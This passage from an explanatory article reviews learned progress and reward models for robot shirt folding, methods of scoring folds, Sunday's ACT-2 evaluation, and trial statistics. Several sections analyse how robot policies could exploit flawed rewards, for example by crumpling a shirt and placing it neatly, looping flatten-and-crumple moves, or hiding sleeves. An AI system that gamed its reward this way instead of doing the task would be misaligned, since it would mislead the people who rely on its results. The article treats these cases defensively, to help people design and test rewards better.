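Without rewind augmentation, SARM scored the robot's attempts too high and missed three of the 12 failures, but its error on demonstrations was slightly lower. A builder who tested only on demonstrations would have chosen the worse model. The team made the test a little easier for every model by setting the cutoff between partial success and failure at the median score of the attempts being tested.

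They then used SARM to train a folding policy on 200 hours of demonstrations of mixed quality, using weighted imitation instead of reinforcement learning. For each chunk of 25 actions, a little under a second, the program subtracts the estimated progress before the chunk from the progress after it. Chunks that gain more than 0.01 get full weight, chunks that lose progress get none, and chunks with smaller gains get partial weight. The policy therefore learns mostly from the parts of each demonstration that moved the task forward.

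The table gives successes out of 12 after 20,000 and 40,000 training steps.

| Training data | Pick up the shirt | Fold it from flat | Fold it from crumpled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weight | 12, then 12 | 0, then 1 | 0, then 0 |
| Only those under two minutes (20 hours) | 12, then 12 | 4, then 7 | 1, then 0 |
| All, weighted by ReWiND | 12, then 12 | 1, then 6 | 1, then 3 |
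| All, weighted by SARM | 12, then 12 | 7, then 10 | 6, then 8 |

SARM's final success rates were 83% when the shirt started flat and 67% when it started crumpled. Its lead over equal weighting is far too large to be luck, but its lead over ReWiND's weights, 8 successes to 3 in 12 trials each, could be. From crumpled, SARM succeeded in all four trials with blue shirts and in two of four each with red and black shirts.

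Using SARM to choose among human demonstrations is safer than using it as a reward, because the policy can't invent new behaviour to raise the score. SARM was also tested as a reward for reinforcement learning, but only for picking up a cube in simulation, so the T-shirt results don't show how accurate its scores would remain if a policy were trained to raise them.

### Learning from comparisons

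Progress is hard to score in a failed attempt. If a robot flattens a shirt, drops it and then pushes it around the table, few people would agree on a progress score for each second, but most would agree that a successful attempt was better. According to the survey, *RL-VLM-F* uses an off-the-shelf vision-language model to make such comparisons and trains a reward model on the results. Chatbot developers use the same method to turn preferences into rewards, except that here a model replaces the human labellers.

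Robometer uses both comparisons and progress labels. Liang and colleagues collected more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people, and generated the comparisons automatically in three ways:

- They pair a successful attempt with a failed one at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores. The more successful attempt wins.
- They pair videos of two different tasks and give the model one of the instructions. The video that matches it wins.
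- They pair a successful clip with a rewound version of itself. The original wins.

The model, built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads two clips together and predicts which is better. Bradley–Terry training would instead score each clip separately and compare the scores. Both clips have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. Other outputs estimate progress and success for the first clip, which serve as the reward for training a policy. Training on comparisons also affects these estimates because all the outputs share the same network.

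For the success output, only the last frame of a demonstration counts as a success. Operators often keep recording after the task is done, so the team checked ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended. Anyone training a detector would benefit from the same check, because without it many frames of finished tasks will be mislabeled.

To see what the comparisons contributed, the team trained versions of Robometer without them and tested these on the unfamiliar recordings.

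| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts (Kendall's tau) | Average score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first measure is common in this field and hardly changes from row to row. A model that reported only the elapsed time would score a perfect 1 on it, because elapsed time always rises steadily. The other two columns show that comparisons make the model much better at telling good attempts from bad ones, and that real failures add a benefit that artificial ones don't.

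### Training a model to state progress

Another option is to train a vision-language model to judge the robot directly. RoboReward takes a video of a whole attempt and outputs a score from 1 to 5. Most public robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a successful attempt at picking up a cup became a failed attempt at picking up a spoon. They also cut some videos short to create partial successes. Hindsight relabelling also changes the instruction, but it does so to turn failures into successes.

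RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter version ranked first of 22 models on a test of 2,831 attempts with human-checked labels, and its 8-billion-parameter version ranked fourth. On a real robot, policies trained on the larger version's scores did better than those trained on scores from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but worse than those trained on human scores.

In simulation, more accurate scoring correlated with better policies (0.83). That is more encouraging than Malik and colleagues' results for chatbots, where policies performed about the same over a wide range of reward-model accuracy. But the robot comparison mostly used versions of one model from different points in its training, so it is weaker evidence for choosing between models from different developers.

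VLAC compares an image from before an action with one from after it and estimates how far the task moved forward or back. A builder can use that estimate directly as the policy's reward. But to find the total progress, the program has to add up many small estimates. If each of 100 comparisons is too high by 0.005, the total is too high by 0.5, enough to make a half-finished fold look complete. In Liang and colleagues' test, VLAC scored only 0.08 for ranking attempts, compared with 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model.

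### Withholding reward when the model is uncertain

All these models give a number even for situations they can't recognise. *RARM* (Reference-Anchored Reward Model; Yang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) adds a check that withholds the reward in such cases. It needs one successful demonstration of the task and works in five steps.

1. The team trains a network to compare short video clips. It learns to give high scores to clips from the same part of a video, and low scores to clips from other parts, other videos or the same part played backwards. The training videos show people, animals and vehicles, with no robot data.
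2. The program cuts the demonstration into overlapping clips and labels each with its position, from 0 to 1.
3. It compares the demonstration with itself to find the highest score each clip can get. The threshold for that clip is 0.5 below this score.
4. As the robot works, the program compares its latest movements with every clip in the demonstration and finds the best match.
5. If the match passes the threshold and lies further along than any earlier accepted match, the policy earns 1 point. Otherwise it earns nothing, and the progress estimate stays where it was.

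Suppose the robot has reached 0.40, and the best possible score for each of the next few clips is 3.0, which makes the threshold 2.5. A match at 0.45 with a score of 2.8 earns a point, but a match at 0.90 with a score of 1.9 earns nothing, even though it suggests much more progress. If the robot undoes its work and repeats it, it earns nothing for the repetition. Using only one demonstration also avoids conflicting labels from faster and slower people.

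The team trained a real two-armed robot on four tasks, starting from a general-purpose policy and allowing 90 practice attempts per task. The table shows successes in 30 tests.

| Task | Before practice | Success label only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Take an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass a container between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
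| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

In the folding task, the robot had to fold a flat shirt into a set final shape. After 30 attempts, RARM and Robometer had only four successes each. Most of RARM's gain came between 60 and 90 attempts, when its total successes rose from 12 to 25. The success label alone helped little because the untrained policy almost never completed a fold.

RARM had an advantage in this comparison because it was given a demonstration of each task on the same robot, while Robometer relied on the written instruction. The paper also doesn't report how much results varied across repeated training runs. Still, the container task is a useful warning, because the policy trained with Robometer did much worse there than the one trained on a plain success label.

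The team also compared the rewards for one successful and one failed attempt at folding, giving a reward only when a model's estimate reached a new high. The failed attempt received 50% as much reward as the successful one under RARM, 88% under Robometer and 97% under GVL. Without RARM's threshold, the failed attempt received 89% more than the successful one. This is only one pair of attempts, but it suggests that RARM's protection against rewarding failure comes mostly from withholding doubtful rewards.

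Because of the threshold, a robot that finds a better way to fold may receive no reward if its folding looks unlike the demonstration. RARM also has trouble with repetitive tasks, because the same image matches several points in the video. And the estimate never falls, so the policy isn't directly penalized for crumpling a half-folded shirt.

### When the policy learns the model's mistakes

Liang and colleagues describe a clear case of a progress model's errors reinforcing a policy's mistakes. They used RoboReward both to score a real robot's attempts and to decide when an attempt had succeeded. It often gave top marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, compared with 85% with Robometer. On a two-stage task, RoboReward also moved the robot on to the second stage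 at the wrong times. The success rate stayed at 20%, while training with Robometer raised it to 70%.

Chen and colleagues found another error that a policy could exploit. In one failed attempt, the robot had almost finished folding a shirt when it crumpled the shirt, then placed the heap neatly in the corner. ReWiND gave the result a high score, apparently because the shirt was where a folded shirt belongs. This policy wasn't being trained with reinforcement learning to raise that score, but one that was could learn to skip the folding, since carrying a heap to the corner is much easier.

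### Testing a progress model before using it

A buyer should begin with recordings of the robot's own failures, including near misses. For a robot that folds laundry, these might include a trapped sleeve, a fold that came undone, laundry left in a heap in the right place, and a towel folded instead of the requested shirt. People label the recordings without seeing the model's scores. The buyer then checks how often the model ranks a better attempt above a worse one.

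A model's false success rate, the share of failed attempts it accepts as successes, has to be measured separately from its overall accuracy. If 90% of the recordings are successes, a model that accepts everything is 90% accurate, even though it catches no failures. The test also has to include enough failed attempts. A model that accepts none of 30 failures could still have a false success rate as high as about 10%, and it takes around 300 failures with no mistakes to bring that limit down to 1%.

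Results on other tasks are a poor substitute for this test. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to detect failures in 100 attempts at seven tasks, and its combined score for catching failures and passing successes averaged 0.81. It scored lowest on folding a towel, at 0.58. Robometer also can't sense contact forces or the firmness of a grip, and no camera-based model can see a crease inside a fold.

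The next step is to repeat the test with a moved camera, different lighting and any new robot the buyer plans to use. This test also needs to include failed attempts. When the RARM team added glare, a colour tint, a black box and a tilted view to a successful attempt, the estimated progress still rose steadily. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether a failed attempt would still get a low score with the same changes.

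If the model does badly, training it on local failures may help. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on a collection of about 11,000 robot failures and corrections, its Kendall's tau on that kind of data rose from 0.44 to 0.80.

Finally, the buyer should train one policy with the model and another with only a person's success labels, give both the same number of attempts, and have people judge the results. This comparison would have exposed the problem with the container task. It is also worth measuring the false success rate again on the trained policy's attempts, because training favours behaviour the model overrates.

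## Scoring a folded garment

Comparisons between folding robots depend on how researchers decide that a garment is folded. They use at least half a dozen methods, and the same shirt can pass under one and fail under another. A 90% success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers defined success.

### Why cloth is hard to measure

A rigid box's position and orientation can be described with six numbers, three for each. A garment needs far more, because simulators often model it as a grid of particles, and even a 50-by-50 grid has 7,500 coordinates. In Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?*, the robotics researcher David Held attributes the difficulty to the number of ways fabric can crumple and the variety of clothes, more than to the fabric itself.

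Most of a folded garment is also hidden from view. A T-shirt folded in half twice has eight layers, and a camera above the table captures only the top one. The starting state is hard to control too. *A Dataset and Benchmark for Robotic Cloth Unfolding Grasp Selection* (2025), which describes a contest at the robotics conference ICRA, considers it infeasible to fully reproduce a garment's configuration, so two real robots never get exactly the same test.

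There is also no single right way to fold a garment. One person folds T-shirts in thirds to fit a narrow drawer, another folds them in half, and a shop wants the collar centred and facing up. In *ClothDojo*, a simulation platform for flattening and folding clothes, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for a compact, flat, rectangular bundle with little material sticking out, without prescribing a crease pattern or proportions. Even this standard rules out a neatly rolled shirt, which some owners would prefer.

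### Overlap with a target outline

The simplest measure compares the garment's outline, as seen from above, with a target outline. Intersection over union (IoU) is

area inside both outlines / area inside either outline.

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the outlines don't overlap. For a cloth folded in half, researchers can compare the upper half with the lower half instead. Knowable Magazine describes a 2024 study in which a robot that followed a fixed path scored 0.41, while AdaFold, a system that adjusts its path during the fold, scored 0.83.

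The success rate is the share of folds whose overlap with the target passes a threshold. In *Learning Efficient Robotic Garment Manipulation with Standardization* (2025), a real-world fold succeeds if its IoU with a human demonstrator's result is above 0.8. Suppose the target is a 10-by-12-inch rectangle, and the robot folds the shirt perfectly but leaves it 1.5 inches off along the longer side. The outlines share 105 square inches and together cover 135, so the IoU is 0.78 and the fold fails. Aligning the outlines before comparing them would fix this, but it would not detect a sleeve bunched up inside the fold.

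The same paper also uses the distance between key points on the garment and their targets. This can catch a twisted or reversed shirt whose outline looks right. It works best while the garment is flat, because folding hides many of the points.

### Coverage and wrinkles

Coverage is the area a garment takes up on the table, seen from above, divided by the largest area it could cover. It works well for scoring flattening, and the ICRA contest used it because it is objective and generally agrees with people's impressions of how well a cloth is unfolded. It can't score a finished fold, since folding is meant to reduce coverage.

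Coverage also misses small wrinkles. If ten wrinkles each take up 2 mm of a shirt 60 cm wide, the shirt becomes 2 cm narrower and its coverage is still about 97%. A separate smoothness score can help, but someone has to build it. An earlier system called SpeedFolding trained a network to estimate smoothness. *LaGarNet* (2025), another garment-flattening system, avoids that work by using overlap with the flat outline instead. Its basic reward for each move is

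max(tanh(change in coverage + 2 × change in IoU), 0),

where tanh keeps the reward below 1. If both measures rise by 0.2, the robot earns tanh(0.6), or about 0.54. A move that crumples the garment again earns 0 instead of a negative reward, so a robot could earn 0.54 repeatedly by flattening and crumpling the same shirt. LaGarNet makes this unattractive by paying 0.7 for every move that ends with coverage of at least 95%. The crumpling loop earns only 0.27 per move on average.

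### Counting completed stages

Researchers can also score a long task by how many of its stages the robot completes, much as SARM uses labelled stages to estimate progress. In *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their robot model, LingBot-VA, on folding trousers. The task had three stages: two folds and then placing the folded trousers. LingBot-VA succeeded in 14 of 20 trials (70%) and completed an average of 2.30 of the 3 stages (77%).

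The trial records explain the difference. Two attempts failed at the first fold, and four got through the first fold but not the second. Every attempt that got through the second fold ended with the trousers in place. An engineer improving this robot would therefore start with the second fold, but could not have learned that from the success rate alone. The comparison model, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in six trials and failed at the first fold in the other 14, so its success rate and stage score were both 30%.

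On a six-stage task with clothes, the two measures put the models in opposite orders.

| Model | Successes in 20 trials | Stage score |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 7 (35%) | 48.8% |
| π0.5 | 6 (30%) | 62.9% |

LingBot-VA tended either to finish the task or to fail at the start. It scored at most half a point out of six in nine trials, while π0.5 scored that low in four. π0.5 often folded the garment and then failed to place it. According to the main text, LingBot-VA did better by both measures on all six tasks in the paper, but the detailed scores for this task contradict that. The difference of one success is too small to matter. The choice of stage score matters more, because it depends on how much a folded shirt in the wrong place is worth to the user.

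Stage scores also depend on how graders award points, and here they gave half points for poorly executed stages. Two LingBot-VA trials scored 5 out of 6, but the one that lost half a point each for flattening and placing counted as a success, while the one that did everything properly except placing the garment counted as a failure.

### A sequence of stages and a footprint

Yang and colleagues, who developed the RARM reward model, used a stricter rule for their folding results. The robot has to fold one side of a flat orange shirt across with both arms, turn the shirt by 45 degrees, and fold it again with the left arm. An attempt succeeds only if the robot completes all three steps in order and the folded shirt lies inside a target area on the table.

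Each requirement rules out failures that the other would allow. A crumpled heap might fit inside the footprint, but the robot would not have completed the stages. A robot could also complete the stages carelessly and leave a shirt too large for the footprint. However, the rule also fails an equally neat fold made in a different order or in the wrong place, and it doesn't directly measure wrinkles. The rule suits a test of whether the robot can repeat one demonstrated routine, which is what RARM's reward trains the robot to do.

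### Scores that combine several qualities

In simulation, a program knows the position of every part of the cloth, including the hidden layers. Huang and colleagues use these positions to compute a fold score from five measurements: how much the garment's area has shrunk, how flat it is, how rectangular its top surface is, how much its layers overlap, and how close it lies to the table. They fitted the weight of each measurement using people's finished folds as good examples and a robot policy's unfinished attempts as bad ones.

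The score classified examples from unfamiliar garments as good or bad with 85.4% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good examples and on bad ones. The bad examples were all unfinished attempts, so this figure measures how well the score separates finished folds from unfinished ones, but not how well it separates neat folds from finished but untidy ones.

An attempt passes if its score stays at or above 0.142 for three seconds. This threshold is far below the average score of successful folds, which was 1.037 for humans and 0.825 for the best policy. Training on human corrections raised that policy's success rate from 60.5% to 70.0%, but the average score of its successful folds fell slightly, from 0.846 to 0.825. The policy may have started to succeed on harder garments, which would lower the average without making any fold worse. Averaging only the successful folds is therefore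 a poor way to compare policies with different success rates.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFolDeX*, a benchmark for real folding robots, argue that policies with similar success rates can differ a good deal in neatness and speed. They grade the neatness of the final state from 0 to 5 and combine three results into one:

FoldScore = 35 × quality + 35 × success rate + 30 × max(0, 1 − time / time limit).

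The weights add up to 100 if quality is the neatness grade divided by 5. One grade of neatness is then worth 7 points, the same as saving 23% of the time limit. A laundry paid by the kilogram might give up a grade of neatness to save that much time, but a clothes shop might not, so the separate results are more useful to a buyer than the total.

### Sunday's evaluation of ACT-2

People can judge qualities that no available program measures well, as long as they apply the same standard each time. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (July 2026) describes one of the most detailed human-graded folding tests to date. ACT-2 is the model that controls Memo, Sunday's home robot. The company ran the test and reported the results itself.

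Sunday argues that a success rate should come with a declared scope, meaning the conditions it covers, and an adaptation cost, meaning the extra data or training each new home requires. It says it fixed both before the evaluation. The scope covered nine types of garment, in sizes from XXS to 8XL:

- T-shirts, polos, blouses and sleeveless tops
- thick and thin long-sleeved tops, which Sunday counts separately
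- trousers, leggings and shorts

The robot worked on beds and other surfaces in rooms it had not seen, and garments started crumpled in baskets, in piles or on the floor. Every attempt used the same model, and Sunday says it used no data from the test homes or their garments to fine-tune or select the model.

Annotators first studied a set of reference folds. One annotator then graded each attempt, a second reviewed the grade independently, and a review lead settled any differences. Sunday fixed the grading rules in advance and published the evaluation videos, so outsiders can check the grades. It doesn't report how often the two annotators agreed.

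An attempt succeeded if the robot folded and stacked the garment without help. Each completed fold started with five stars and lost one for each type of flaw.

| Flaw | What costs a star |
|---|---|
| Overfold | More than 2 inches (5 cm) of excess material folded inward |
| Misalignment | Edges that should meet are more than 2 inches apart |
| Unfolded element | A sleeve, leg or hood sticks out more than 2 inches |
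| Stacking error | The garment overhangs the stack by more than a third of its width, or stacking disturbs the fold |

Sunday chose 2 inches because larger errors leave noticeable bumps and make the garment harder to stack. Measurable limits like these are easier to apply consistently than ALOE's reward criterion, "neatly folded", which a person had to judge.

The robot made 785 attempts and completed 778 folds, with an average of 4.72 stars. No fold got fewer than three. The median time was 2 minutes 13 seconds, including retries, and ranged from 1 minute 14 seconds for shorts to 2 minutes 44 seconds for thin long-sleeved tops. At the average of 2 minutes 19 seconds, a basket of 20 garments would take about 46 minutes. Sunday shows the robot's folds beside a person's and calls them similar, but it gives no star ratings for the human folds.

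### How the threshold makes the result

The same 785 attempts give three quite different success rates, depending on how good a fold has to be.

| What counts as success | Folds | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Folded and stacked | 778 | 99.1% |
| Four stars or better | 765 | 97.5% |
| Five stars | 574 | 73.1% |

Sunday's own figures for the last two rows are slightly higher, at 98.3% and 73.8%, because it divides by the 778 completed folds. The headline figure of 99.1% measures how often the robot finishes the job, but someone who wants every shirt to look right can expect to refold about one in four.

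Even a "flawless" rating depends on the 2-inch limit. A shirt with edges 1.9 inches apart and a sleeve sticking out by 1.9 inches gets five stars, but with a 1-inch limit it would get three. Sunday doesn't publish the measured distances, so nobody can recalculate the results for a stricter limit without going back to the videos. A shirt also loses one star whether its sleeve sticks out by 3 inches or 10.

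Garments with higher success rates were also not always folded more neatly. Leggings had the second-lowest success rate, 96.3%, but 88.5% of the completed folds were flawless, the highest share for any garment with more than seven attempts. Every attempt to fold a polo succeeded, but only 67.4% of the folds were flawless.

Sunday tested garments that people commonly fold and whose fold quality graders could evaluate consistently. It left out socks, underwear, bras and accessories, on the grounds that people normally pair, sort or hang them. This rule is sensible for a reliable test, but it limits the result to the laundry that is easiest to grade. T-shirts alone made up 40% of the attempts. The 99.1% is therefore not the robot's success rate on all of a household's laundry.

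### One shirt under each method

Suppose a robot folds a shirt to match the 10 by 12 inch target. The body of the shirt is in the right place, but a sleeve 4 inches wide sticks out by 3 inches. The shirt is slightly wrinkled, and the robot took four of the five minutes allowed.

| Method | Result | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|
| IoU above 0.8 | 120/132 = 0.91, a pass | Wrinkles, hidden layers and time |
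| Coverage | No useful score for a folded shirt | The quality of the fold |
| Stages completed | Full marks, or half a point off for the sleeve | How far the sleeve sticks out, and time |
| Ordered stages and footprint | A failure if the sleeve crosses the edge of the footprint | How close the fold came to passing |
| ClothDojo's fold score | Probably a pass, if the shirt were in a simulator | Time, and perhaps the difference between tidy and merely finished |
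| FoldScore, with a neatness grade of 4 | 28 + 35 + 6 = 69 out of 100 | Which fault lost the points |
| Sunday's success rule | A success | Every fault in the fold |
| Sunday's stars | 4 out of 5 | Wrinkles, time and the size of the error |

The IoU test passes this shirt and fails the perfect fold that lay 1.5 inches out of place. The methods also differ in how much they reward the robot for spending its last minute tucking in the sleeve. Doing so would earn a fifth star but raise the FoldScore only from 69 to 70, because the better grade adds 7 points and the extra minute subtracts 6.

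### What a policy would learn from the stars

Sunday uses the star rubric to evaluate folds and doesn't describe it as a training reward. But a builder with a working rubric may be tempted to train on it, so it matters what a policy would learn from it. The rest of this discussion is inference from how policies respond to other rewards.

The policy would have no reason to make a good fold better, since tucking in a sleeve that sticks out by 1 inch earns no extra reward. A robot's results vary from one attempt to the next, so the policy would probably learn to leave some margin below the limit. If the sleeve's final position varied with a standard deviation of half an inch, aiming for 1 inch would keep it within 2 inches about 97.5% of the time. Training would then leave the typical sleeve sticking out by an inch.

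Stars would be a sparse reward for bad folds, because reducing a 10-inch error to 3 inches is progress but earns no extra star. A penalty for each inch of error would reward improvement whether or not the error is already within the limit. The builder could still use the stars to report results.

Wrinkles wouldn't lower the score unless they moved an edge by more than 2 inches, so the policy might stop smoothing the cloth if smoothing didn't help it earn stars. The score also wouldn't reward speed unless the builder added a time penalty. The policy could raise its score by pushing a loose sleeve out of sight, like the trapped sleeve that a labeller can't see. The overfold rule helps only if the grader notices the extra cloth.

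Failed attempts need a score too. Sunday's average of 4.72 stars covers only completed folds, which is reasonable for a separate measure of quality. But a policy trained on that average could raise it by abandoning blouses and other difficult garments. Counting each failure as zero stars would remove that incentive and lower ACT-2's average only slightly, to 4.68.

### How much twenty trials can show

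Even a perfect measure gives an uncertain success rate when the number of trials is small. A robot that succeeds in 14 of 20 trials might have had a lucky or an unlucky day. A common way to calculate the plausible range is the Wilson interval, which *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) uses for its robot tests. With p for the observed success rate, n for the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

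[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For the trousers, p is 0.7 and n is 20, which gives an interval of about 48% to 85% for the robot's true success rate.

A small number of trials can still reveal a large difference. RARM's 25 successes in 30 folding trials give an interval of 66% to 93%, compared with 12% to 41% for the 7 successes of the policy trained on success labels alone. Chance in the test trials can't plausibly explain that gap. Smaller differences need far more trials. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a test needs about 356 independent trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. At three minutes each, that is nearly 18 hours of folding per policy, without counting resets. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that measuring a single success rate to within ten points takes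 about 100 trials.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that comparisons need fewer trials when they use measures with more than two outcomes and statistical tests that allow researchers to stop early. With more than two outcomes, a near miss and an immediate failure count differently, so each trial provides more information. The builder has to choose the measure before seeing the results, because otherwise someone scoring the six-stage clothes task could pick whichever measure favoured the preferred model.

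Sunday's 785 attempts give a much narrower interval for the overall success rate, about 98.2% to 99.6%. The rates for individual garment types are less certain. All seven attempts at sleeveless tops succeeded, but that is compatible with a true rate as low as 65%. For blouses, 18 successes in 19 attempts give a range of 75% to 99%.

These intervals assume that the attempts are independent. *Physical AI* notes that shared equipment, operators or continuous operation can make robot trials resemble one another. Fifty shirts from one bedroom provide less evidence about other homes than one shirt from each of fifty bedrooms. Sunday doesn't give the number of homes in its test, so the uncertainty about performance in a new home could be larger than the interval shows.

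### Why towels are easier to score

Many of these difficulties don't arise in a commercial laundry. Popular Science reports that the French startup Gobano Robotics ran its robot for an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, where it picked white towels from a heap and folded them. Gobano claims a 99.5% success rate and 68% of a human worker's throughput.

A towel is a rectangle with no sleeves, collar or hood. If the towels are all the same size, one target outline fits all of them, and overlap between the edges measures most of what matters. The laundry also chooses a single way to fold them, so graders don't have to allow for different owners' tastes. Gobano's 99.5% and Sunday's 99.1% come from very different tasks.

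The Gobano figure also depends on how the company counts difficult towels. When the robot gets stuck, it can put a towel back in the heap and try again later. Suppose it gives up on one towel in five each time and folds the rest properly. Every towel eventually gets folded, so the success rate is 100% per towel but 80% per attempt. Retrying works well for a laundry, where the stack at the end of the shift is what matters. But if the company reports the rate per towel, the wasted attempts show up only in the throughput, so the two figures have to be read together. At 68% of a worker's speed, the robot does about 12 hours of human work in 18 hours.

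Pierce (2025), in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*, reports that a pair of robots from Dyna Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds, with 99.4% success at 60% of human speed. The robots took each napkin from a stack and folded it four times. Starting from a stack also simplifies the task, since the robots don't have to untangle a crumpled heap.

### A checklist for folding claims

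A reader can test any claim about a folding robot with these questions.

1. What exactly counted as a success? "Folded and stacked" and "flawless" gave 99.1% and 73.1% for the same robot.
2. What are the tolerances, and would half the tolerance change the result much? Published measurements or full videos make it possible to check.
3. Which faults cost nothing? Wrinkles, trapped sleeves and a collar on the wrong side are common omissions. Unfolding a few of the finished garments will reveal some of them.
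4. Which garments did the test include, and who chose them? Look for the number of each type as well as the total.
5. How did each garment start? Popular Science notes that LG's home robot CLOiD took 30 seconds to fold a towel that a person had already laid out in front of it.
6. Did anyone help? In an account published by Physical Intelligence (2026), the company Weave says that remote specialists step in at its laundromat robots to reach "presentable final folds". A claim should state how often this happens.
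7. What happened to abandoned attempts? Divide the successes by everything the robot tried, including garments it put back.
8. How long did a garment take, including retries, and how long does a person take with the same garments?
9. Who graded the folds, did they know which robot had made them, and how often did two graders agree?
10. How many trials were there, and in how many different homes or laundries? Calculate the interval before comparing two robots, and treat a difference of one or two successes in 20 as a tie.
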